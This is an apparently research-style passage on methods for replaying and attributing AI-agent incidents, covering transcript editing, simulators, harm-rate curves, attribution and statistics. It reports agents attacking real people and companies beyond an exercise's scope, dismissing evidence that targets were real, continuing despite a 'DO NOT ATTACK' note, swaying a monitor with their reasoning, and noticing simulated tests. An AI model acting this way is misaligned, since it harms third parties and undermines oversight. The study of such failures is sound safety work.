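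The researchers added between 0 and 16 clarifications, in steps of two, to this corrected summary. Each gave evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the network was the real internet, such as the fact that an account had existed long before the exercise. They chose random combinations of clarifications that were compatible with one another. They drew 25 samples for each number of clarifications, or 225 per model, and tested ten models. The model resumed the task for up to 50 turns, while the offline simulator answered its commands based on the original transcripts. The simulator was AISI's version of Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model, the auditor, plays the environment for another. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer instead of letting it continue the task.

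Editing the summary has an advantage over editing the transcript because a fact added to the summary looks like something the agent learned earlier. If the researchers had inserted it into an old tool output, the agent would have appeared to ignore it in hundreds of later passages of reasoning. The AISI incident also involved compaction, so resuming from a summary is fairly ordinary for a model.

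This method has two drawbacks. First, every condition corrects "persona" and "sim", so even the version with no clarifications differs from the original, and the experiment can't show how much those words contributed. The correction makes the people look more real, so it can hardly explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking. Second, the summary still contains the agent's plan, including a ranked list of next steps for the attack. With many clarifications added, the same document describes the targets as real people outside the exercise and proposes ways to compromise them. An agent that had known this earlier might never have written the plan. The replays therefore measure whether new information stops an attack already under way, which is a harder test than whether it would have prevented one.

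### Checking the rerun against the original

The part of a run that comes from the log can be checked by exact comparison. SymTrace compares each call's position and content with the log and aborts at the first mismatch. All of its reconstructed prefixes matched exactly. Canale and Soulis also ran an exact-replay check on ReplayRCA. Chronicle's check is looser because it only counts how often each kind of call occurs, so it misses two calls in swapped order. For steps the model has to generate again, Shah reports an action-match rate, which is how often the model repeats the recorded action. Only a model running locally with a fixed random seed matched exactly.

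An exact prefix doesn't guarantee the same ending. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, three replays with identical prefixes gave three different unsupported answers. So every experiment needs a baseline in which the investigators change nothing and see how often the original behaviour comes back. If it comes back often, the rerun has probably kept whatever caused it.

A baseline in which the original action rarely recurs is harder to interpret. The internal research model's decision to stop recurred in only 5.5% of Anthropic's unedited reruns. The decision may have been unlikely in the first place, as Anthropic suspects, or something in the simulated outputs may have made stopping less likely, and the baseline alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing the first turn of each rerun with the later turns would help, because the first turn comes before any simulated output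 and so can't be affected by a bad simulator.

A simulator can also bias the result by giving the agent evidence in its outputs. As their attack went on, replayed Mythos 5 runs increasingly described the maintainer as simulated, and the simulator might have given them reason to. Järviniemi and colleagues checked this by showing Opus 5 the tool calls and outputs from 25 replays, without the agent's reasoning, and asking whether the outputs linked the maintainer to the exercise. Opus 5 judged the outputs to be evidence against a link in 18 replays, neutral in six, and evidence for a link in one. The check is useful but not independent, because Opus 5 had also written the outputs.

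Length limits can also distort a comparison. AISI ran its rebuilt scenarios without further compaction, and Claude Opus 4.8, which reasons at great length, reached the length limit before finishing in 153 of 200 runs. Its rate of harmful actions might have been higher if it had finished them.

### When the agent notices the simulation

The most serious threat to fidelity is simulation awareness. The usual worry is that an agent that recognizes the simulation will take actions it would avoid in reality, so reruns will overstate the harm rate. The 2026 incidents add another difficulty because Mythos 5 wrongly called the internet simulated in the original run. In a rerun with simulated outputs, the same statement is true, and the agent may have good evidence for it.

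AISI therefore separates two kinds of remark. An agent in a capture-the-flag exercise may suppose that a website is a copy set up by the organisers, which is a reasonable suspicion in any such exercise. It may also state that its tool results are fabricated, meaning that no command ran at all. The second remark is the better sign that the agent can tell the rerun from a real run. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the rebuilt scenarios on eight models. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other six models in under 10%. In the replays of the incident itself, Mythos 5 considered the possibility at all in only 9% of runs.

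AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the incident replays for this reason and gave its results only in an appendix. That seems right. Keeping only the runs in which the model made no such statement would leave a small, unrepresentative sample, and the model may still have noticed the fabricated results in those runs without writing it down. Single-turn reruns from the original transcript would be a better fallback, since they contain no fabricated results.

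Measuring awareness is error-prone. AISI's tools sometimes missed GPT-6 Astra's remarks when applied to whole transcripts, because its reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models. Souly and colleagues therefore had each message and block of reasoning assessed separately. The remarks were also sometimes wrong. The model found a real bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, but it also called a file's fingerprint synthetic for having 63 characters when it had 64. Models sometimes call their surroundings simulated in real use too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for the company's internal traffic.

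Language models make mistakes on some tasks that real computers do perfectly, and an agent can easily catch these mistakes. Souly and colleagues gave the auditor tools for computing things like fingerprints and prompted it to watch for its own common mistakes. When the agent pointed out an inaccuracy, the auditor could use extra turns to go back and write a better output. These repairs make the simulation more convincing, but the agent's best catches may be missing from the final transcripts. Awareness rates measured after repairs therefore probably understate how often the auditor makes mistakes.

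Researchers can also test a simulator without starting from an incident. For AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, researchers took real coding tasks from AISI's own use of Claude and ran summaries of them through an earlier simulator. When asked, three Claude models could not reliably tell the simulated transcripts from the real ones. They could still recognise AISI's alignment tests when asked, apparently from the task rather than the surroundings. Those models date from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's 89% suggests that the result does not hold for the newest models.

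### What an outside investigator lacks

Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read it or feed it to another model. Rerunning it on Mythos 5 requires access to that model, which Anthropic offers only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The internal research model and the early version of Opus 4.6 were never public. Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, has filters against hacking. When Anthropic tested these filters on the three main transcripts, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, so they would almost immediately stop an outsider who tried to continue an incident on Fable 5.

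An outsider with access to the right model may still lack the exact text the agent acted on. If the provider hides the chain of thought, the investigator has to restart the agent without it or with a summary in its place. Redaction also changes the text. AISI's published version of the edited summary replaces names, addresses and dates with placeholders, which would be an obvious clue to a model that its surroundings might not be real.

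Once a provider retires a model, outsiders can no longer rerun it, even with a complete log. They can test a successor, but that only measures the successor's harm rate. Models with openly published weights don't have this problem, because anyone can keep a copy. For other models, an outside review depends on what access the developer grants and for how long. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers conversations with staff, who may share confidential information, and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It runs for eight weeks at first, with an option to extend.

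## Finding the step at which the harmful action became likely

The transcript shows when the agent ran the harmful command, but the command may have become likely hours earlier. To find out when, investigators restart the agent from successive points in the transcript and measure how often it goes on to cause harm from each one.

### The harm-rate curve

Let $r_t$ be the harm rate of the prefix that ends after action $t$ and its tool output. Then $r_0$ is the harm rate of the task alone, before the agent has done anything. If the harmful action is number $T$, then $r_T = 1$, because the harm has happened by then. The curve of $r_t$ against $t$ can start anywhere but has to end at 100%, so the changes from step to step, $J_t = r_t - r_{t-1}$, add up to a fixed total:

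$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} J_t = 1 - r_0.$$

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, apply the same sum to failed coding runs, using the success rate instead of the harm rate. They divide each step's change by the total to get its share of the responsibility. A step with a negative share made failure less likely.

The decision point is a step with a large $J_t$. If the harm rate before such a step was low, the step could easily have gone differently. This is because the harm rate before a step is the average of the harm rates after its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If the rate rises from 15% to 75% in one step, outcomes at least that bad had a probability of at most 20%, since 20% of 75% is already 15%. If the agent deletes the database in nearly every rerun from the start, the harm rate is high from the first action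 and has no large jump. The cause then lies in the task or the model, and no single step explains much of the harm.

### A search with 400 continuations

Suppose the disk-space agent deletes the customer's database at action 200. Measuring all 200 prefixes with 20 continuations each would take 4,000 continuations. The investigators can manage with 400 if they start with a coarse curve. They restart the agent from ten evenly spaced prefixes, 20 times each:

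| Actions in the prefix | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful continuations out of 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 19 |

The jump lies between actions 100 and 120. They now halve that interval five times, drawing 40 continuations at each new prefix and keeping the half that contains the jump:

| Actions in the prefix | Harmful continuations out of 40 | The jump lies between |
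|---|---|---|
| 110 | 5 (12.5%) | 110 and 120 |
| 115 | 31 (77.5%) | 110 and 115 |
| 112 | 4 (10%) | 112 and 115 |
| 113 | 6 (15%) | 113 and 115 |
| 114 | 30 (75%) | 113 and 114 |

The decision point is action 114. At this step, the agent wrote that the database looked abandoned and put it on a list of things to clear. It deleted the database 86 actions later. The prefixes ending at actions 113 and 114 differ by the agent's reasoning, its command and the tool output, so the investigators should also compare the harmful and harmless continuations from action 113. If the harmless ones ran the same command and got the same output, the reasoning probably caused the difference in outcomes.

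A jump of 60 percentage points is hard to miss with these sample sizes, but smaller jumps are easier to miss. If the rate rises only from 30% to 50%, a sample of 40 falls on the wrong side of the 40% midpoint about 10% of the time, so about 40% of searches with five halvings will choose the wrong half at least once. The coarse curve can also mislead, because the investigators pick the largest of several noisy differences. With 20 continuations per prefix, a curve whose true rate is 50% at every prefix will more often than not have two neighbouring prefixes that differ by 25 percentage points or more. Drawing fresh continuations on both sides of the apparent jump guards against this.

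Continuations from early prefixes are also long. If each one runs to the point where the original run ended, the 400 continuations total about 39,000 actions, nearly 200 times as many as the original run. Cutting the reruns short, which investigators will want to do for incidents of more than 1,000 actions, changes the curve. If reruns last only five turns, a prefix from long before the deletion will have a harm rate near zero even if the agent has already decided to delete the database, and the curve will always jump shortly before the deletion. Investigators can avoid this by counting an earlier event as harm, such as the agent writing down a plan to delete the database.

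Shen and colleagues' agents had a budget of 100 steps, and each continuation got only the steps that remained. To check whether this affected the result, they repeated the coarse stage on ten runs, giving each continuation the full 100 steps. In six of the runs, the step with the largest change stayed within three steps of its original position.

### Several jumps and slow drifts

Halving works when the rate jumps only once. If the rate rises from 5% to 45% at action 60 and from 45% to 90% at action 150, each halving keeps the half with the larger rise, and the search ends at only one of the two steps. The coarse curve will usually show both rises, and the investigators can then search each interval separately. They will miss a rise that reverses before the next prefix they sample.

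The search works less well when the probability of the harmful action rises slowly over many steps. Both halves of the interval then contain about the same rise, so chance decides which half the investigators keep. The search still ends at a single step, but that step may account for only two or three percentage points of the rise. Investigators should check how much of the total rise the step explains before they report it.

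Measurements by Shen and colleagues suggest that drifts are common. They had two open-weight Qwen models fix real software bugs and used each bug's own tests to judge success. For failed runs, they built curves of the success rate by restoring the environment at different steps and continuing from there. On a schedule similar to the one above, they ran 8 continuations every five or ten steps, halved the intervals containing up to three large drops, and ran 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. This took about 276 continuations per run. A single drop made up at least half of the total loss in 17 of the stronger model's 47 failed runs and 20 of the weaker model's 60. In the rest, the loss was spread over several steps.

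Even this schedule often missed the step with the largest drop. In simulated repeats of the search on the measured curves, it found that step 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. Shen and colleagues therefore trust the point of no return more, which they define as the earliest step from which the upper confidence bound on the success rate stays at or below 15%. They found one in all 47 runs, at a median of six steps after the largest drop. The equivalent for a harmful action is the earliest step from which the harm rate is reliably above 85%. When the curve drifts, this step is better to report than a single decision point.

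These were ordinary task failures, so the proportion of drifts among harmful actions could be quite different. The runs also came only from tasks that the model solved in two to six of eight attempts, which left 21 of 150 tasks for the stronger model. That selection makes sense, because a curve that starts near its end value has little room to change, but it means the 17 and 30 don't describe failures in general.

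### Committing to a plan and carrying it out

In the invented run, the agent commits itself at action 114 and acts at action 200. Real runs often have a similar gap between commitment and action. In 35 of the 47 failures, the step with the largest drop in success rate came no later than the agent's first change to the code. In one of these runs, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. After step 5, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6, the agent adopted the wrong theory that the spacing had to be handled in a different part of the code, and searched for that part. The search itself was harmless, but from then on 0 of 32 continuations succeeded.

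Three of the four models that read this transcript placed the first mistake at step 17, where the agent stated the theory in full. The fourth chose step 49, a test run that passed. Across all runs, 66% of the steps these models chose showed no drop in the success rate, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. Nearly a third of the steps they chose were code edits, compared with only 6% of the steps with the largest drops. The models apparently choose the step where a mistake becomes visible, which is often well after the agent committed to it.

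Where the transcript is cut also matters. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents act under risk, marks the step at which the risky information arrives, always in a user message or tool output, and the first later action that carries out the agent's decision. To test the decision, it cuts the transcript after the last outside message before that action, which removes any reasoning and commands the agent wrote in between. If the prefix ended with "I will delete the old database", the rerun would mostly measure whether the agent does what it has just written.

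Cutting the run just before the sentence that announces the plan may still be too late. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted agents at many points in their reasoning and forced them to act at once. The preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the reasoning also contained an explicit commitment, the preference had nearly always settled before it, by a median of 523 tokens. This doesn't prove that the agent couldn't still have changed its mind, because the settling point was identified in hindsight from a single stretch of reasoning. Sampling full continuations from the same points would show how often the agent changes its mind.

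Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from near the point where it made its plan to publish the package. A restart just before the upload would have shown only whether the model backs out at the last moment.

### Earlier work on tokens and sentences

The curve comes from research on single answers to test questions. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through GPT-3.5's answers token by token. At each position they took every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, drew 30 continuations from each, and weighted the final answers by the tokens' probabilities. They then used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in the resulting curve. This took about a million tokens per answer, so they analysed only 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

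In one example, the model had to identify an actress born on a certain date. The correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". Almost every continuation from there ended with Mia Sara. In a maths problem, one such jump came at an opening bracket before an unimportant remark. The share of answers with at least one jump ranged from zero on a coin-flipping task to 63% on a task about joining letters.

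Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, moved from tokens to sentences, which are easier to interpret and far fewer. They took 20 solutions to hard maths problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and drew 100 continuations at each sentence. If $S$ is the original sentence, $T$ its replacement in a rerun, and $A$ and $A'$ the final answers with $S$ and with $T$, they define the importance of $S$ as

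$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. The condition $T \not\approx S$ keeps only reruns in which the new sentence means something different. Without it, a sentence that the model nearly always writes would look unimportant just because the reruns contain it too. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that removed ideas can come back later in the text. When they do, the measure still understates what the sentence contributed.

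By this measure, the most important sentences were those that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. The older method, which stops the model and forces an answer, ranked calculations highest. In one problem, which asked how many binary digits a certain number has, the model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its 13th sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first. The share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, then rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer missed this change, presumably because the model had not yet done the calculation that gives 19. Similarly, forcing an agent to act as soon as it has decided to clean up old databases could miss the effect of that decision.

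Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) found in *Forking Fast* that most of the unevenness in such curves was sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of continuations. With 1,000 continuations per token, only a few sharp jumps remained. Investigators can therefore pool neighbouring prefixes wherever the curve is flat. In the invented run, the first six prefixes together give 7 harmful continuations out of 120, or about 6%, which is much more precise than the estimate from any one of them. Pooling across a jump would blur it, so *Forking Fast* first locates the jumps and pools only between them. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, pooling this way improved the estimates about as much as tripling the sample. It didn't help with the largest jumps, and sampling only every 16th token more than doubled the error near jumps. The experiments used small models and multiple-choice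 questions, so the exact gains may not carry over to agents.

### Causal Agent Replay

Causal Agent Replay, the tool by Shah, applies resampling to whole agent runs. It offers five interventions on a recorded step:

- drawing the agent's action again from the same model
- forcing a particular action
- replacing the tool output
- editing the history
- letting a different model take over from that step

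The agent then decides everything afterwards anew, many times over, and the tool reports the rate of bad outcomes with a confidence interval.

Attribution uses the first intervention, which redraws an action without changing the agent's situation. Because the recorded run ended in harm, redrawing action $k$ lowers the harm rate from 1 to $r_{k-1}$, an effect of $1 - r_{k-1}$. This effect can't be credited to action $k$ alone, because the rerun also redraws every later action. In the invented run, redrawing the first action lowers the harm rate from 100% to 5%, even if that action only listed a directory, because the agent gets another chance at action 114. Early steps will therefore tend to have large effects whether or not they matter.

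Shah's remedy is the point-of-commitment rule, which attributes the harmful action to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. After that step, resampling the agent's decisions no longer prevents the action. In Shah's example, a support agent obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message and issues a refund. The tool identifies the step at which the agent decided on the refund as the cause, rather than the step that issued it.

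But the rule doesn't find the largest jump. On the ten coarse prefixes of the invented run, with 95% bootstrap intervals, it would pick the restart after action 140, where 4 of 20 continuations were still harmless. Its choice also depends on the sample size. After action 180, one harmless continuation in 20 isn't distinguishable from none, but ten in 200 would be, and the rule would then pick that later point. If an agent always has some small chance of backing out, the rule would pick its last step given enough continuations. Investigators could prevent this by setting a minimum effect in advance, much as Shen and colleagues do with their 15% limit.

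Sometimes two steps cause harm only together. The disk-space agent might delete the database only if it has both decided that nobody uses it and skipped the backup check. Suppose each mistake independently has a 30% chance of happening when the agent decides again. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, and the harm rate falls from 100% to 9%. Redrawing only the second step lowers it to 30%. These drops of 91 and 70 percentage points add up to 161, far more than the 91-point drop from redrawing both steps.

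Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors. Let $v(S)$ be the harm rate when the steps in the set $S$ keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws the others. Here $v$ is 0.09 with neither step fixed, 0.3 with one and 1 with both. Fixing a step first adds 0.21, and fixing it second adds 0.7. Averaging over the two orders gives each step

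$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.21 + 0.70) = 0.455,$$

and the two shares add up to exactly 0.91. Shah tested the estimator on an artificial model with this structure plus a third, irrelevant step, and it returned 0.44, 0.45 and about zero.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah validated the tool on only two synthetic models. That is a good check on the arithmetic but weak evidence about real agents. Three steps give eight sets $S$, but 200 steps give too many to measure, so Shah samples random orders instead. A deeper problem is that the Shapley value needs runs in which a later action is fixed while the agent redraws earlier ones. In a real transcript, the recorded action 114 may refer to a file that the agent never created in the new run. The result would be a history that could never have happened, and the harm rate after it would be hard to interpret.

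### ReplayRCA

ReplayRCA, the benchmark by Canale and Soulis, tests whether one well-chosen action could have saved a failed run. A model reads the transcript, picks a step $t$ and proposes a replacement action $a'$. The benchmark restores the simulated back office to its exact state before that step, carries out $a'$, and lets the original agent continue five times. It does the same with the agent's own action $a_t$ as a paired placebo. (This placebo leaves the text alone, unlike a placebo edit.) The score, called causal repair, is the difference in success:

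$$\hat\rho(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t),$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ completes the task and 0 otherwise. The placebo removes the successes that the agent would have had anyway.

The test set contains 62 failures with an average of 66 steps. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred when the agent tried the task again and that replay alone rarely fixed. Thirteen models served as diagnosers. Their causal repair scores ranged from 32 percentage points to 51, with Grok 4.7 the highest, but none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. There were five failures that no model could repair.

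Models that agreed with the majority about the decisive step were not necessarily good at repairing the run. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the majority most often but ranked eighth in causal repair. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45 to 28 when it had to intervene at the last step, although always naming the last step does well on some collections of labelled failures. GPT-6.1 Sol was also worse at preventing failures than at explaining them afterwards, scoring 31 when it had to watch the same runs live and intervene without knowing how they would end.

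Five continuations per step are enough to estimate an average over 62 failures, but too few to estimate the chance of recovery at a single step. In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because of the email it sent at step 43. Nine models corrected the email, and for each of them, four or five of the five continuations succeeded. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded. The placebo had three successes at step 42, one at step 43 and none at step 34. These three placebo rates could easily reflect the same underlying chance of recovery, so the jumps in a curve drawn through them could be noise.

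Canale and Soulis distinguish repairing a run from finding what caused it to fail. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a diagnoser gets full credit for saving the run at either step. For harmful actions, this means that late repairs explain almost nothing. Replacing the deletion at action 200 with a question to the database's owner would usually save the database, whatever had led the agent to delete it. The exception would be an agent that asks the question and then deletes the database anyway, since its commitment to deleting it evidently didn't depend on that one action.

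## Telling a systematic failure from a chance one

If 14 of 20 continuations are harmful, the next 20 from the same prefix could easily include only 11 harmful ones. Before calling an action typical of the model or a fluke, investigators have to estimate how far the harm rate in their sample might be from the true rate, and consider whether the result applies beyond the prefix they sampled.

### How much a count can establish

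In one of their replays, Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to a summary that already contained all 16 clarifications. Mythos 5 continued its attack in 3 of 25 continuations, or 12%. The usual textbook interval around that figure runs from −1% to 25%, and a harm rate can't be negative. Wilson's formula behaves better with small counts. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ continuations, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the limits are

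$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 3 in 25, the interval is 4% to 30%, so Mythos 5 might ignore such a section anywhere from about once in 25 runs to nearly once in three. But the section clearly had some effect, because the model attacked in all 25 continuations without it (an interval of 87% to 100%).

If none of $n$ continuations is harmful, the harm rate $r$ could still be as high as about $3/n$, because the probability of seeing no harm, $(1-r)^n$, falls to 5% at that rate. With 25 harmless continuations, for example, the rate could be up to about 12%. In the AISI incident, AISI found no unsanctioned action in 44 runs across the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but their average rate could still be as high as 7%. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 continuations with no harm.

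Comparing two conditions takes more samples than most people expect. Suppose that giving the disk-space agent's machine a neutral name lowers the harm rate from 45% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, investigators need about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.435}{0.04} \approx 85$$

continuations per condition. With 20 per condition, they would detect it only about a quarter of the time. A drop from 45% to 35% would need about 370. So "no significant difference" in a small experiment is weak evidence that an edit did nothing. If 9 of 20 continuations are harmful under both names, the true effect could still be around 30 percentage points in either direction.

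These intervals cover only chance variation between runs. When Anthropic rebuilt a capture-the-flag scenario and ran it 150 times, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The Wilson interval is 75% to 87%, but the model running the scenario was trying to provoke harmful actions, which probably introduces a larger error that the interval doesn't cover.

### More draws or more prefixes

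Sampling 500 continuations from one prefix would estimate that prefix's harm rate to within about four percentage points. It would provide very little information about how often the agent deletes databases in general, because all 500 share the same task, machine and earlier reasoning.

How much this matters depends on how much harm rates differ between prefixes. Let $R$ be the average harm rate over prefixes, and let

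$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{R(1-R)}.$$

This is 0 if every prefix has the same harm rate, and 1 if each prefix leads to harm either always or never. With $m$ prefixes and $k$ continuations from each, the sample is worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent runs for estimating $R$. For $\rho = 0.5$, 500 continuations are worth:

| Prefixes | Continuations from each | Equivalent independent runs |
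|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 100 | 5 | 167 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 |

Anthropic asked Mythos 5, at many points in the transcript, whether its actions might do real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers right after dangerous actions and in 17% after other actions. Anthropic notes that taking more samples from the same actions would hardly have made the comparison more precise, because repeated samples from one action are highly correlated. The fixed number of dangerous actions in the transcript therefore limited how precise the comparison could be.

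AISI's rebuilt scenarios come closer to the third row of the table. Järviniemi and colleagues ran Mythos 5 five times in each of 100 scenarios, and it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of the 500 runs. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points if all the runs were independent, and about 10 if the five runs of each scenario always ended the same way. The true margin lies between the two, assuming that the scenarios are a fair sample of such tasks. An automated pipeline wrote all of them, so they may resemble one another more than real tasks do.

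The design in the last row of the table is the most efficient for estimating $R$, but sampling one continuation per prefix can't show whether the harm is concentrated in a few prefixes or spread across many.

### Transcripts picked because they went wrong

Investigators who replay a harmful run start from an unrepresentative prefix, and the size of the bias can be calculated. If they pick a harmful run at random, each prefix's chance of selection is proportional to how often it leads to harm, so the average harm rate of the selected prefixes is

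$$\frac{\sum_x P(x)\,r(x)^2}{\sum_x P(x)\,r(x)} = R + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{R}.$$

This is never below $R$, and it is far above $R$ when harm is concentrated in a few situations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 disk-space runs reach a position with a harm rate of 50%, while the other 900 have a harm rate of 1%. About 59 runs will end in harm, 50 of them from the dangerous position, so $R$ is 5.9%. Someone who replays one of the 59 will most likely measure a harm rate of 50%, which is correct for that position but more than eight times $R$.

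The 2026 investigations were even more selective. Of the four Opus 4.7 runs, Anthropic looked most closely at the one with the most aggressive actions, and AISI concentrated on its most severe transcript. This was reasonable because the worst case most needs explaining, but the harm rates from those replays don't carry over to the other runs.

The overall rate is also hard to interpret because it depends on which transcripts are counted. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Software picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Those incidents comprise seven runs, or one in 69 million. The July rate was about one in 23,500. The difference comes almost entirely from including transcripts in which nothing like this could have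 happened. The number of harmful runs is uncertain too, because the July search missed a set of transcripts with internet access that included the fourth incident.

To estimate general risk, investigators need prefixes chosen without regard to how the run ended. For GPT-6 Astra, Souly and colleagues excluded the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing and tested the model five times in each of the remaining 90. This keeps the worst early results from inflating the estimate, but the rate from those 90 is probably slightly too low for all 100.

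### Correcting for grader errors

Nobody reads thousands of continuations by hand, so the count usually comes from a grader, which makes mistakes. Let $s$ be the share of harmful continuations that the grader flags, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. If the true harm rate is $r$, the grader flags a share $q = sr + f(1-r)$, and therefore

$$r = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

A grader that is adequate for a common behaviour can be useless for a rare one. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful continuations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If it flags 12% of a sample, the corrected harm rate is $(0.12-0.05)/0.85$, or about 8%. If it flags 5.5%, the corrected rate is about 0.6%, and nearly everything it flagged was a false alarm.

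To estimate $s$ and $f$, people have to label some continuations without knowing the grader's verdict. These must include continuations the grader didn't flag, because reading only flagged ones reveals false alarms but not missed cases. Anthropic read through flagged outputs but could not check all of its graders' labels.

Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, and the formula supports this. If $s$ and $f$ are the same in both conditions, then $q_1 - q_2 = (s-f)(r_1-r_2)$. On average, the grader above would report a true difference of 20 points as 17, and would report no difference where none exists. However, an edit may change the grader's error rates as well as the agent's behaviour. If an edit makes the agent write "this is simulated" more often, a grader that reads the reasoning may excuse more of the harmful actions, much as Mythos 5's reasoning swayed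 Anthropic's monitor. Showing the grader only the commands and outputs would avoid this.

### The stop that rarely recurred

The internal research model's decision to leave a real company alone recurred in only 5.5% of Anthropic's reruns, which lasted up to ten actions. Anthropic does not state how many reruns it drew. A count of 11 out of 200 would give a Wilson interval of 3% to 10%, while 3 out of 55 would give 2% to 15%. The rate fell to 0% when the researchers made the company's name fictitious. This is evidence against the whole 5.5% being false alarms by the grader, because a grader that made so many errors would presumably have flagged some of those reruns too.

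Even an accurate 5.5% leaves open what the model would have done later. Anthropic describes two possibilities. If the decision to stop is roughly independent from one stretch of ten actions to the next, the chances add up. Over ten stretches, or 100 actions, the model would stop in

$$1-(1-0.055)^{10} \approx 43\%$$

of runs, and over 300 actions in about 82%. The model would then be fairly likely to stop eventually, and the lucky part of the original run was that it stopped so early.

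The decisions may instead be strongly correlated. Some continuations might treat the company as real and stop at once, while the others explain the evidence away and never return to it. The share of runs that stop would then stay at 5.5% however long the runs lasted. In an intermediate case, 11% of continuations would have an even chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, and the rest would have none. The first ten actions would again give 5.5%, but the total would level off at 11%.

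Anthropic is unsure which possibility is more likely, but strong correlation seems the better guess, because each new action starts from a transcript containing the model's earlier excuses. In the incidents it studied closely, Anthropic also found that a reminder of the task's scope had less effect after the agent had taken a few more turns. Full independence would require the model to judge the situation afresh every ten actions, and there is little sign of that in these transcripts.

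Investigators could settle the question by taking 20 continuations that did not stop and drawing 20 new ones from the end of each. The stopping rate should be around 5.5% at all 20 endpoints under independence, but near zero at nearly all of them under strong correlation. The main difficulty is that simulated tool outputs would make up more and more of the transcript.

### The mistake that usually recurred

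The same model had earlier concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. That could also have been a fluke, especially since the evidence was mixed. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage location was missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered too fast for a real connection. When Anthropic replayed this deliberation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

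Anthropic gives no sample size for this figure either, but that matters less here. Even 15 wrong conclusions out of 20 would put the rate between 53% and 89%, so the agent probably reached the wrong conclusion more than half the time.

A mistake can recur often because the model's reasoning was biased or because the evidence was misleading. To check whether the evidence was misleading, Anthropic showed each piece separately to another instance of the model, which judged that 66% of the pieces pointed to the real internet. In the original reasoning, the model had interpreted only 31% of them that way. This suggests that the model's situation, not just the evidence, pushed it towards the wrong answer.

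### Recurrence across whole runs

In two of the incidents, investigators also had several separate runs from the start.

All four Opus 4.7 runs in Anthropic's report mistook the same real company for the fictional target. If those were the only runs of the exercise, the rate of this mistake would be at least about 50%. If there were 40 runs and only these four made the mistake, the rate would be between 4% and 23%. The real company's name was nearly identical to the target's, which is an obvious common cause.

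The four runs may also have influenced one another. During the attack, the model found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. A later agent could take such accounts as evidence that the company was part of the exercise. Late in the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 considered whether the organisers had added one of the users to the database as the flag.

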